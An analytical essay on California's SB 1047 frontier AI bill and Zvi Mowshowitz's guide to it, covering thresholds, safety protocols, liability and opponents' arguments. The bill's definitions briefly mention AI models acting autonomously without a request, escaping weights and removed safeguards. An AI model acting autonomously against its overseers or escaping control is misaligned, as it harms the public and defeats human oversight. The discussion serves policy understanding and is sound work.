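# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Guide to SB 1047" and the case for California's frontier AI bill

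## What SB 1047 would have required, clause by clause

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write, publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between March and August. The Senate first passed the bill in May. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom received the bill on 9 September and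 vetoed it on 29 September.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter mostly about AI. He had written about earlier versions of the bill in February and May 2024. On 20 August he published *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), which opens with a short summary, goes through the bill's whole text with long quotations, and then answers about thirty objections. He concluded that the bill should pass. Legislators amended the bill again two days later, so some of his quotations differ from the final text.

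### The amendments of August 2024

The text Mowshowitz read had just come out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee with a large set of changes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Many of the changes followed its suggestions, though not all of its suggestions went in, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* (2024) noted. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024). The main ones were these:

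| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Large fines | Possible without harm or imminent risk | Only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk |
| Certifying compliance | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with no new criminal liability |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division and a five-member board | The existing Government Operations Agency and a nine-member board |
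| Fine-tuned models | No fixed dollar floor | A $10 million floor that no agency could change |
| Specific safety tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release |
| Safety plans | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding regulations |

Most of these changes loosened the bill, though the publication requirement and binding audit rules tightened it. The committee also dropped a requirement that cloud providers and developers charge uniform prices, so the section numbers in the final text skip from 22604 to 22606.

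### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost itself, using average cloud prices at the start of training. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further to change what it does) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation from 2026.

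An early version of the bill had no dollar threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and had a second test that could cover models below that line, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Mowshowitz describes the second test as "equivalent capability" to what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024, and recalls that everyone hated it.

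Mowshowitz's short summary assigns responsibility for fine-tuned models by money alone. Above $10 million the fine-tuner is responsible, and below it the original developer is. Further down, he adds as a detail that the fine-tuning must also meet a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. At 2024 prices, this threshold was harder to meet than the $10 million one. A chip roughly equivalent to an Nvidia H100 of that time performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2 an hour, so one dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. At that rate, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, and 10^26 cost about $139 million. Somebody who spent $30 million on fine-tuning a covered model would get about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. That meets the money threshold but not the operations threshold, so the original developer would still be responsible.

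Mowshowitz expected prices to change this. He was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and he presumed that 3 × 10^25 would cost less than $10 million by then. On the figures above, the price of an operation has to fall by 28 per cent for the first forecast to come true and by 76 per cent for the second. That means renting the same chip for $1.44 an hour in the first case and 48 cents in the second, or renting a newer chip that does proportionately more work for the money. A 28 per cent fall in a little over two years is a modest expectation for computer hardware, but a fourfold improvement is a much bolder one, and he was right to hedge it.

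His statement that the state could raise the operations thresholds but not lower them rests on the same forecast. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have done either. As long as $100 million bought only 7.2 × 10^25 operations, a lower threshold would have covered models that the original one left out. The dollar floors, which only a new law could change, would have limited how many models a lower threshold could add.

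The bill called copies and lesser modifications of a covered model covered model derivatives, and the original developer stayed responsible for them. Mowshowitz reads this category as including every cheap fine-tune. But under the bill's wording, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, a $1 million fine-tune was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. The drafters are unlikely to have intended this, and section 7 directed courts to construe the act liberally, so a judge would probably have adopted Mowshowitz's reading. A developer's lawyers could still have argued for the literal one.

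### Critical harm and safety incidents

Nearly every duty in the bill refers to "critical harm", which has four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- losses on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
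- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A covered model or a derivative must have caused the harm or materially enabled it. Materially enabling harm means contributing significantly beyond what was available by other means. The bill sets no numerical threshold for "mass casualties".

Mowshowitz's paraphrase is narrower than the bill's definition. He ties the $500 million to critical infrastructure throughout, but under the bill, damage by an autonomous model counts regardless of what property is damaged. He quotes the final, open-ended branch without comment, though it is the one a court would have had the most room to interpret.

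The bill then excludes three kinds of harm. The first is harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second is harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is harm that was not caused or materially enabled by the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model. For this third exclusion, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* (2024) predicts that judges will ask whether the malicious actor could have done the harm anyway.

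The bill's exclusion for public information covers only what an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources. Mowshowitz describes a broader exclusion, covering anything that anyone could have got elsewhere. Calvin gives the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon recipe. It would be in scope, even though every paper is public and an expert could have done the same.

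A "safety incident" is an event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm in one of four ways: a model acts on its own, without a user's request; somebody steals, leaks or misuses the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), or the weights escape; technical or administrative controls fail critically; or somebody makes unauthorized use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm. Mowshowitz adds that the event must result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care, but the definition he quotes has no such condition. A company with excellent security would therefore still have had to report the theft of its weights by a foreign intelligence service.

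### Duties before training

SB 1047 would have required developers to do three main things before training a covered model: put in place cybersecurity suited to the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded adversaries; be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly; and adopt a written safety and security protocol (SSP).

A full shutdown would have meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. The limit to copies the developer controlled matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mowshowitz points out that a developer would not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines, and both the bill and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirm this. A developer deciding on a shutdown would also have had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

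SB 1047 would have required the developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, specifically enough that an outsider could check whether the developer had followed them. The SSP would also have had to describe a testing procedure, explain how the tests accounted for the model being modified later or used to build other dangerous models, and state when the developer would order a shutdown and how the SSP itself could change. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying it out. The developer would have chosen the tests and safeguards.

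The developer then had to publish the SSP, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and let the Attorney General see the full version on request. It had to review the plan every year, publish any material change within 30 days, and keep the full text for five years after the model left public use.

Mowshowitz overstates how much the bill would have made public. He lists safety test results and an assessment of the model's catastrophic risk among the things developers must publish, but the bill's final text requires them to publish only a redacted SSP and a redacted audit report. Developers would have had to record and keep their test results, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests, and send the risk assessment to the Attorney General. An outsider might have obtained the risk assessment through a public-records request, because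 the bill exempts SSPs and audit reports from such requests but not the risk assessment. Some test results might also have appeared in the audits. Mowshowitz thinks transparency is the main thing the bill adds to existing law, so this error weakens his argument more than any other in the guide.

### Duties before use or release, and every year

Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, to the model. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

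These duties would have applied before any use of the model beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Mowshowitz describes them as duties before release, but a company that used an unreleased model to write its own software would also have had to complete the assessment first.

From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required a yearly independent audit of each developer's compliance, with a report on any failures and on the developer's internal controls. An earlier proposal, in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), would have started audits in 2028. Because the state had until 1 January 2027 to write the binding rules for auditors, the first audits under the final bill could have taken place without them. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with the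 first due within 30 days of a model's first use or release. Developers would also have had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to believe that one had happened.

Developers also had to "consider" guidance from federal standards bodies and the state. Mowshowitz rightly calls this a weak duty.

### What "reasonable care" means

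Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, is the caution a prudent person would use in the circumstances. California already applies it to everyone under section 1714(a) of its Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites. Mowshowitz illustrates it with a driver who speeds through a stop sign at night without headlights and has to pay for the crash. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents, and nobody has to prove that an activity is safe. The test is objective, although one of the dictionary entries Mowshowitz reproduces calls it subjective, so a developer's sincere belief that it had been careful would not have been enough.

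The bill listed four things for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: how good the SSP was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' SSPs for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

Developers already owe this duty, as Mowshowitz stresses, but the bill would have let the state enforce it earlier. A negligence suit for damages normally requires an injury. Under the bill, failing to take reasonable care would itself have been a violation, and the Attorney General could have sued before anyone was hurt.

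### Penalties and court orders

For a first violation, a developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for a later one, up to 30 per cent. Courts would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid. For a model with $150 million of training compute, the maximum fine would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Developers could also have owed damages, including punitive damages, and these could have been far larger than the fines. A $15 million fine is 3 per cent of the $500 million loss in the bill's definition of critical harm.

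Mowshowitz's short version ties these fines to critical harm, but the clause, which he quotes correctly later, set a much lower threshold. It covered any violation on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety, without requiring proof of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

Short of that, the Attorney General could have asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A developer that never wrote an SSP, but had neither harmed nor endangered anyone, would have faced an order and possibly legal costs, but no fine. Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so one would have been hard to get. The August amendments also removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies. Contracts that shifted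 liability onto customers would have been void, and a court could have disregarded a corporate structure that a company had built to escape liability.

### Computing clusters

Besides developers, the bill would have regulated operators of very large computing clusters. For any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, operators would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work. A cluster counted if its theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations a second and its network was fast enough. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

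SB 1047 would have fined operators and auditors who broke the rules up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations. Mowshowitz worried that some might choose to pay the fines rather than comply.

### Whistleblowers, the Board and CalCompute

Developers could not stop employees from reporting to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the act's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could report a dangerous model even if it was not a covered model and the company was not breaking any law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who used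 it.

Mowshowitz places the Board of Frontier Models in section 22609 and says it would adjust the thresholds and write the audit rules. In the final text, section 22609 is a one-line clause that defers to federal law, and the Board appears in a separate part of the bill. The Government Operations Agency would have written the thresholds, audit regulations and safety guidance, none of which could take effect without the Board's approval.

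The Governor would have appointed five of the nine members, the Senate Rules Committee two, and the Speaker of the Assembly two. The Governor's five would have been one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Mowshowitz wrote that the other four seats carried no requirements, but the final text reserved the Speaker's two for academics with expertise in AI, a requirement the 22 August amendments may have added. No member could have held a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, which would have made it hard to fill the industry seat from the companies that knew most about frontier models.

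The last operative section proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. A 14-member consortium was to design it and report by 1 January 2026, but only if the Legislature first budgeted money for it.

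## Mowshowitz's case for the bill

### Why he wanted it passed

Mowshowitz calls SB 1047 "a transparency bill" at heart. If someone in national security asked him what they needed most, he writes, he would answer "visibility". He expected publishing safety plans to help before anything went wrong. Outsiders would look for flaws in a developer's plan, and other companies would copy the good parts. A company with a poor plan would face public criticism, and if the danger was serious enough, the Attorney General would ask for a court order. He hoped this scrutiny would push companies to write better plans from the start. If a disaster happened anyway, the victims' lawyers could compare what the company had promised with what it had done.

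Part of this depended on outsiders seeing test results, which the final bill did not require developers to publish. A critic reading a redacted plan could have noticed that a company never tested whether its model would help someone make nerve agents, but if the company had run the test and got an alarming result, the critic would not have known. Discovering that result would have been mainly up to the auditor, the Attorney General or a whistleblower.

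Mowshowitz also thinks reasonable care is the best standard available, and he considers three alternatives. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for any harm its model caused, however careful it had been. A government checklist would have to work even if companies tried to game it. If companies want officials to tell them when they have done enough, officials will have to evaluate models before release. He assumes readers will like all three less than reasonable care, and he discusses them in only a few lines.

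Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor whom Mowshowitz cites in the guide, argues against strict liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Powerful AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so a developer that had to pay for every harm would hold back useful things, such as information on safe doses of a common medicine. Strict liability also works badly for harms large enough to bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to choose the safer way. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and then it would owe nothing.

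Mowshowitz's other main argument is that it is better to pass a law before an AI system causes a catastrophe. If no rules exist when one happens, he expects legislators to write a much harsher law, in a hurry and with little idea of what the companies have been doing. But a catastrophe would also have led to calls for a harsher law if SB 1047 had already been in force. The argument works only if the bill would have made a catastrophe less likely or left the state better informed when it wrote the next law. Mowshowitz believed it would do both, so this argument depends on his argument about transparency.

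### Misreadings of the bill

Much of the guide corrects claims about the bill's contents. Mowshowitz heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the state could not lower the $100 million threshold. He is right that only a new law from the California Legislature could have lowered it. Many of the fears about small companies depended on the belief that the state could lower it without one.

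Mowshowitz is also right that the shutdown duty covers only copies of a model under the developer's control. Opponents had said that the bill would ban open-weight models, because nobody could comply with the duty after releasing the weights. Mowshowitz calls the limit to developer-controlled copies a special exemption for open models, and worries that it could be a serious security problem, because nobody could recall a dangerous model once people had downloaded it.

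Academics and nearly all startups fell outside the bill because they spend far too little on training and fine-tuning. Mowshowitz accepts that the bill could have affected them indirectly, if a large company withheld a model they would have used. He adds that leaving California would not have helped them, because a model cannot be open in Texas and closed in California.

Some of the claims Mowshowitz labels false are forecasts or judgements. One is that startups would leave the state, which he offers to bet against. Another is that the bill deals with "imaginary" risks. He responds by citing the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update seems to have caused more than $500 million of damage. That shows a computer failure can do damage on the scale the bill covers, but it is little evidence of how likely an AI model is to cause such damage. He grants that someone who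 thinks the risks are small enough could reasonably oppose the bill.

### Objections that the amendments had already met

The August amendments had already addressed the complaints that no developer could give "reasonable assurance" of safety and that the state would set the threshold for fine-tuned models absurdly low.

Mowshowitz also treats as moot the fear that a new Frontier Model Division would look for more things to regulate. The amendments reduced this worry but didn't remove it. They eliminated the Division, but the state would still have issued audit rules every year for only a handful of companies.

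### Questions of judgement

Mowshowitz says the annual audit is the first requirement in the bill that one might reasonably call an otherwise unnecessary cost. To estimate that cost, he cites a question he posted on Manifold, a prediction market, where traders gave an 81 per cent chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000. He admits that few people had traded on it, and thinks the true chance was higher. He concludes that audits would be very unlikely to cost more than 1 per cent of a model's training compute. At $500,000 a year, audits for a $100 million model would reach 1 per cent after two years and 1.5 per cent after three. His estimate therefore holds only if the audits are cheaper, the model is more expensive or the model is in use for only a short time. The question also covered only whether such an audit would be available, not what most developers would pay or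 how much time their own staff would spend on it. Still, even several times his figure could have been small compared with the cost of training.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar guess in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024), a post based on Mowshowitz's reading of an earlier version of the bill. He thought safety testing probably added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training, partly because most of the big companies already did it.

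Critics complained that the thresholds were arbitrary, and Mowshowitz replies that a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is arbitrary too. Legislators had first tried a more flexible rule, but critics feared that officials would abuse it, and only fixed numbers could address that fear. Other critics wanted the law to apply to models with dangerous capabilities instead of expensive ones. He answers that the spending threshold only decides which developers have to test their models for those capabilities. A law that relied on a particular benchmark would be easy to evade, because a developer could train its model to fail it.

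Mowshowitz answers the objection that it was too early to regulate by pointing out that the major AI companies expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, within three to five years, or one to three product cycles. He says that with progress this fast, any response comes either too early or too late, and that a law built around disclosure is the right kind to pass while little is known. This argument is persuasive only if the companies' forecasts deserve some weight.

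Mowshowitz agrees that a federal law would be better, but he had given up hope that Congress would pass a similar one soon. If Congress did, the federal law would take precedence and California would have lost little. He also sympathizes with the view that the rules for computing clusters belonged in a separate bill, but not enough to oppose SB 1047.

### The "already illegal" dilemma

Some opponents called the bill pointless because the law already punishes negligence that causes harm. Mowshowitz first lists what the bill would add, including whistleblower protection, disclosure, audits and suits by the Attorney General. He then turns the objection against opponents who also called the bill a threat to their industry. His argument runs as follows:

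1. Existing law already makes a developer liable if it fails to take reasonable care and harm results.
2. SB 1047 requires the same reasonable care.
3. So any release plan that the bill would stop was already unlawful, and any lawful plan remains lawful.
4. If a developer cannot release a model with reasonable care, it should not release the model.

It follows that a company that calls the bill a ban on its business is admitting that its business depends on negligence.

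The last premise is nearly true by definition, because courts decide what is reasonable by weighing a risk against the benefits of taking it. They can also find that an activity should not go ahead at all. Ramakrishnan quotes Lord Reid, a British judge, who said in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. In 2014 a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks negligence law can fault a developer's precautions but not its decision to release a model. The cases support Ramakrishnan's view, though no court had yet applied them to a frontier model.

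Whether developers are already liable for what strangers do with their models is less certain. The general duty is fairly clear. An article in Lawfare explains that companies owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, agrees in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that no law protects software from liability. But judges can limit the duty. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, even though some will foreseeably drive badly.

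Ramakrishnan writes that "it is not clear just how much liability exposure" developers should have when other people misuse or modify their models. He rejects the view that they should have none, which he attributes to some people in the industry. Two California decisions he cites show how a developer might defend itself. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the court refused to hold the maker of a defect-free component liable for other companies' defective products, partly because such a maker could hardly insure against them. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the court discussed refusing to recognize a duty because of the consequences for the community. A developer could use both arguments if someone else fine-tuned its model for cyberattacks. It would have a much weaker defence if its own model stole money or encouraged a child to commit suicide.

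Negligence law covers injury and property damage, but covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If a cyberattack closed a port for a week and cost businesses $500 million without damaging any property, many of them might have no claim under existing law. The bill did not specify whether its $500 million of "damage" included such losses. If it did, the bill went further than negligence law.

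SB 1047 expressly required developers to take care over derivative models as well as the original. Mowshowitz believes developers already had this duty and the bill only made it unambiguous. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, written by the bill's supporters, likewise says the bill provided more clarity than existing law. But a company that had a good chance of persuading a judge it owed no such duty would have lost that defence. Its release plan could have been lawful before the bill and unlawful afterwards, which the dilemma rules out.

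Enforcement can also change a business's costs even when its legal duty stays the same. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that current law falls short partly because it requires provable negligence. Ramakrishnan notes that victims may struggle to find expert witnesses because many independent specialists used to work for the AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Under SB 1047, published plans and audit reports would have given victims better evidence, and the Attorney General could have sued without waiting for victims to do so.

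The bill would have cost careless companies the most, but careful ones would still have needed audits and lawyers, and might have lost a case they deserved to win. Ramakrishnan accepts that legal costs and mistaken verdicts can discourage useful releases even under negligence law, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early. A company could therefore have worried about the bill without planning to be negligent.

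The best reply on Mowshowitz's side is to accept that the bill would have changed developers' costs, and to argue that it needed to. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Average damage to society | Average loss to a liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
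| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The last two columns follow from his figures and the fact that the developer cannot lose more than it owns. Under strict liability, the basic programme is cheapest for the developer, at a total of $60 million. Negligence law leads to a better result if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer then pays $50 million and escapes liability. But the comprehensive programme is clearly worth its price to society. If courts demand it, a developer that considers only money will spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy rather than spend $200 million on safety. A court order before release does not depend on how much the developer could pay after a disaster. SB 1047 kept the power to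 seek such an order, though the Attorney General would have found one hard to get.

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, because a victim's lawyer can use their findings against them. He concludes that society needs regulation before harm happens, with government or neutral experts checking that developers look for dangers and reduce them. SB 1047 would have provided some of this by requiring tests, records and audits. A careful company's plan and test records could also have helped it prove in court that it had taken care. This is a good reason to pass the bill, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the bill could not have affected a lawful business.

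### What he concedes

Mowshowitz admits that the bill could have stopped some companies from releasing a model's weights, but he says this would have happened only if release created a risk of catastrophe that the company could not reasonably reduce. In that case he wants the company to wait. Alexander also expected that companies would eventually have to stop releasing the weights of models able to help build weapons, unless somebody invented safeguards that users could not remove. Neither says much about cases where release helps defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan thinks this could become common for models with hacking skills, and a court weighing harms and benefits could then find release reasonable.

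Mowshowitz also accepted that the August amendments had weakened the bill, and he thought the danger justified a stronger law. In *AI #78* (2024), his newsletter of the same week, he wrote that the amended bill had a better ratio of benefits to costs but would do less good overall. In a hypothetical case, cutting a bill's benefits from 10 to 6 and its costs from 5 to 2 would raise the ratio from 2 to 3 but lower the net gain from 5 to 4. He also saw a "definite risk" that a company would "roll the dice", since nobody could hold it to account if everyone died or the company had already collapsed.

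At the end of the guide he gives three "good" reasons to oppose the bill:

- disbelief in catastrophic harm from AI;
- opposition to nearly all regulation on principle;
- a belief that companies should deploy AI even when they are negligent about catastrophe, because the benefits are greater.

Few people would hold the third view as he states it. Reasonable care already takes benefits into account, as he stresses elsewhere. If a release does more good than harm and no reasonable precaution would make it safer, a court should not call it negligent. A more plausible version is that judges and juries will misjudge this balance, especially after a disaster, when the harm is obvious and the benefits are spread among millions of people.

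The list also leaves out an objection he concedes just after it, that compliance might cost much more than he believes and achieve much less, so that the bill's costs would exceed its benefits. This is the most common reason to oppose any law, and someone could hold it while taking catastrophic risk seriously, supporting regulation in general and condemning negligence. Leaving it off the list makes the bill's reasonable opponents look more extreme than they need to be.

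Drawing on Richard Hanania's account of civil rights law, Alexander also suggests that courts and agencies may gradually read into a law things its authors never intended. He supported the bill anyway because he thought it was better drafted than most. But someone who trusted the text less, especially its open-ended definition of critical harm, could have voted against it for this reason alone.

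## The opponents' case and where the two sides really differed

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon opposed SB 1047, as did most of the venture capital industry and several leading AI scientists. Some of their complaints concerned clauses that legislators removed in August 2024, but their main complaints also applied to the final bill.

### The case against the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked the bill on 6 August, nine days before the amendments, in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (Li, 2024). She objected that a developer would be liable when somebody else misused its model, although no developer can foresee every use, and she expected developers to become defensive. She argued that universities would suffer because they have little computing power of their own and their students learn from open-weight models. She also objected that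 the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, wrote about the amended bill in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* on 29 August 2024, the day after the Assembly passed it. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb, so Ng wanted laws about the finished products. He also thought the bill's requirements were so unclear that companies would need large numbers of lawyers, a cost that would fall hardest on free models. He thought having fewer open models would make AI less safe, because outside researchers use them to find flaws. He accepted that some amendments had made the bill "less bad", including the dollar thresholds and the end of the perjury penalty.

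OpenAI also responded to the amended text. In a letter of 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). Federal agencies know the most about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Kwon warned that states would compete with them for the few available specialists. He also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

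Dean Ball, the policy writer, was more worried about how the state would later use its powers. He set out the argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* in mid-2024, when the bill still included a Frontier Model Division. In his scenario, which requires no corruption or lawbreaking, catastrophes turn out to be rare and the Division has little to do except file paperwork. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI models the Division already regulates, and the teachers' unions want the state to act. The Division's staff want to prove their worth and protect their budget, so they re-examine a company's safety certificate, judge it inadequate and encourage a lawsuit. Legislators reward them with more staff and wider powers.

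Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) focused on how the bill would affect developers. Before the August amendments, Meta vice president Rob Sherman wrote to legislators that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups", depend on standards that did not exist and fragment regulation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Fortune (2024) reported in July that opponents feared liability for what customers did with a model. After the amendments, a16z's Martin Casado called them "window dressing", according to SC Media. His criticism was fair on liability, because developers still had to take care over cheap modifications that other people made.

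AEI, a conservative think tank, likened this liability to penalizing car makers for road accidents. But car makers are liable when their carelessness contributes to a crash, and liability under SB 1047 likewise depended on whether the developer took reasonable care. The harder problem is deciding what care a developer can take once anyone can download and change its model.

### Would companies stop releasing open models?

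The most careful argument about this took place in the comments on *In Support of SB 1047*, a blog post by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years at OpenAI. The post defended the version of the bill that the Assembly had passed. A reader, Aaron Roth, asked whether a developer would have to assess every model that someone could make from its own with $9.9 million of fine-tuning. Another, Nick Moran, replied that the problem was worse, because the bill also counted other modifications, and combinations with other software, as derivatives and set no spending limit on those.

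Aaronson answered with a hypothetical case in which a company's tests show that its model can help an ordinary user start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse, then publishes the weights. Somebody else removes the refusals in a day, and a third person uses the modified model to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the company would be guilty of something like reckless endangerment, and that if the law stopped it from publishing, it would be working as intended.

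Moran replied with a harder case, in which the developer removes all virology from the training data so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to reveal. An attacker with private research papers trains a second model on them, spends $9 million fine-tuning the first, connects the two and spends hundreds of millions more running them until they produce a weapon. Moran thought the original developer should not be liable but believed the bill would make it liable. He asked supporters either to admit that they wanted to ban such releases or to name a safeguard that would have stopped the attacker.

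The bill protected this developer more than Moran assumed. It required reasonable care, and removing the dangerous data is a serious precaution. The attacker also supplied the missing knowledge at enormous expense. A court would probably have cleared the developer, but the developer could not have been certain of that in advance. The model's general reasoning might have counted as a significant contribution to the weapon, and then the exclusion for models combined with other software would not have applied.

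The models companies were releasing in 2024 looked more like Aaronson's example. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Brookings accepted that a jury might therefore find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, and added that the jury might reach the same verdict under existing law.

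Ball remained unconvinced after the veto. On the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), he said he could not see how the bill's final text was compatible with open versions of much more capable models. Meta cannot monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded, unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT. In his August article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Ball wrote that the federal AI Safety Institute had recently recommended precautions against misuse that no open developer could adopt, and he expected California's guidance to do the same. Developers would only have had to consider that guidance, but a plaintiff's lawyer could still have asked why they ignored it.

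The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener, the bill's author, pointed to his concessions, including the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limit on shutdown duties. These helped people who build on open models more than companies deciding whether to release one. A firm that gives its model away has little revenue to offset even a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit, so the bill would probably have discouraged some releases, including a few harmless ones. Nobody on either side estimated how many releases it would have discouraged.

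### Could officials stretch the words?

This dispute was about the last category of critical harm, other grave harms "of comparable severity". The bill had a similar clause from the start, and Ball quoted it in February in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*.

A reader of Mowshowitz's guide imagined how a politician might use the bill's clause on "other grave harms". In this scenario, Governor Newsom sees an insulting AI-generated image online, calls it a threat to democracy and asks the Attorney General to shut down Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. The Attorney General explains that the law covers only catastrophes, and Newsom replies that nothing could be more catastrophic. The reader expected judges to follow the text, but thought they could read the clause broadly enough to cover misinformation.

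Mowshowitz was confident that the courts would apply the law as written, and offered to bet on it. The reader instead proposed betting that, if the bill became law, the Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance on misinformation, deceptive images or other subjects unrelated to weapons and hacking. Mowshowitz answered that this was a much weaker claim, since non-binding guidance is not a judgment against a company, and the reader pointed out that Mowshowitz had not taken the bet.

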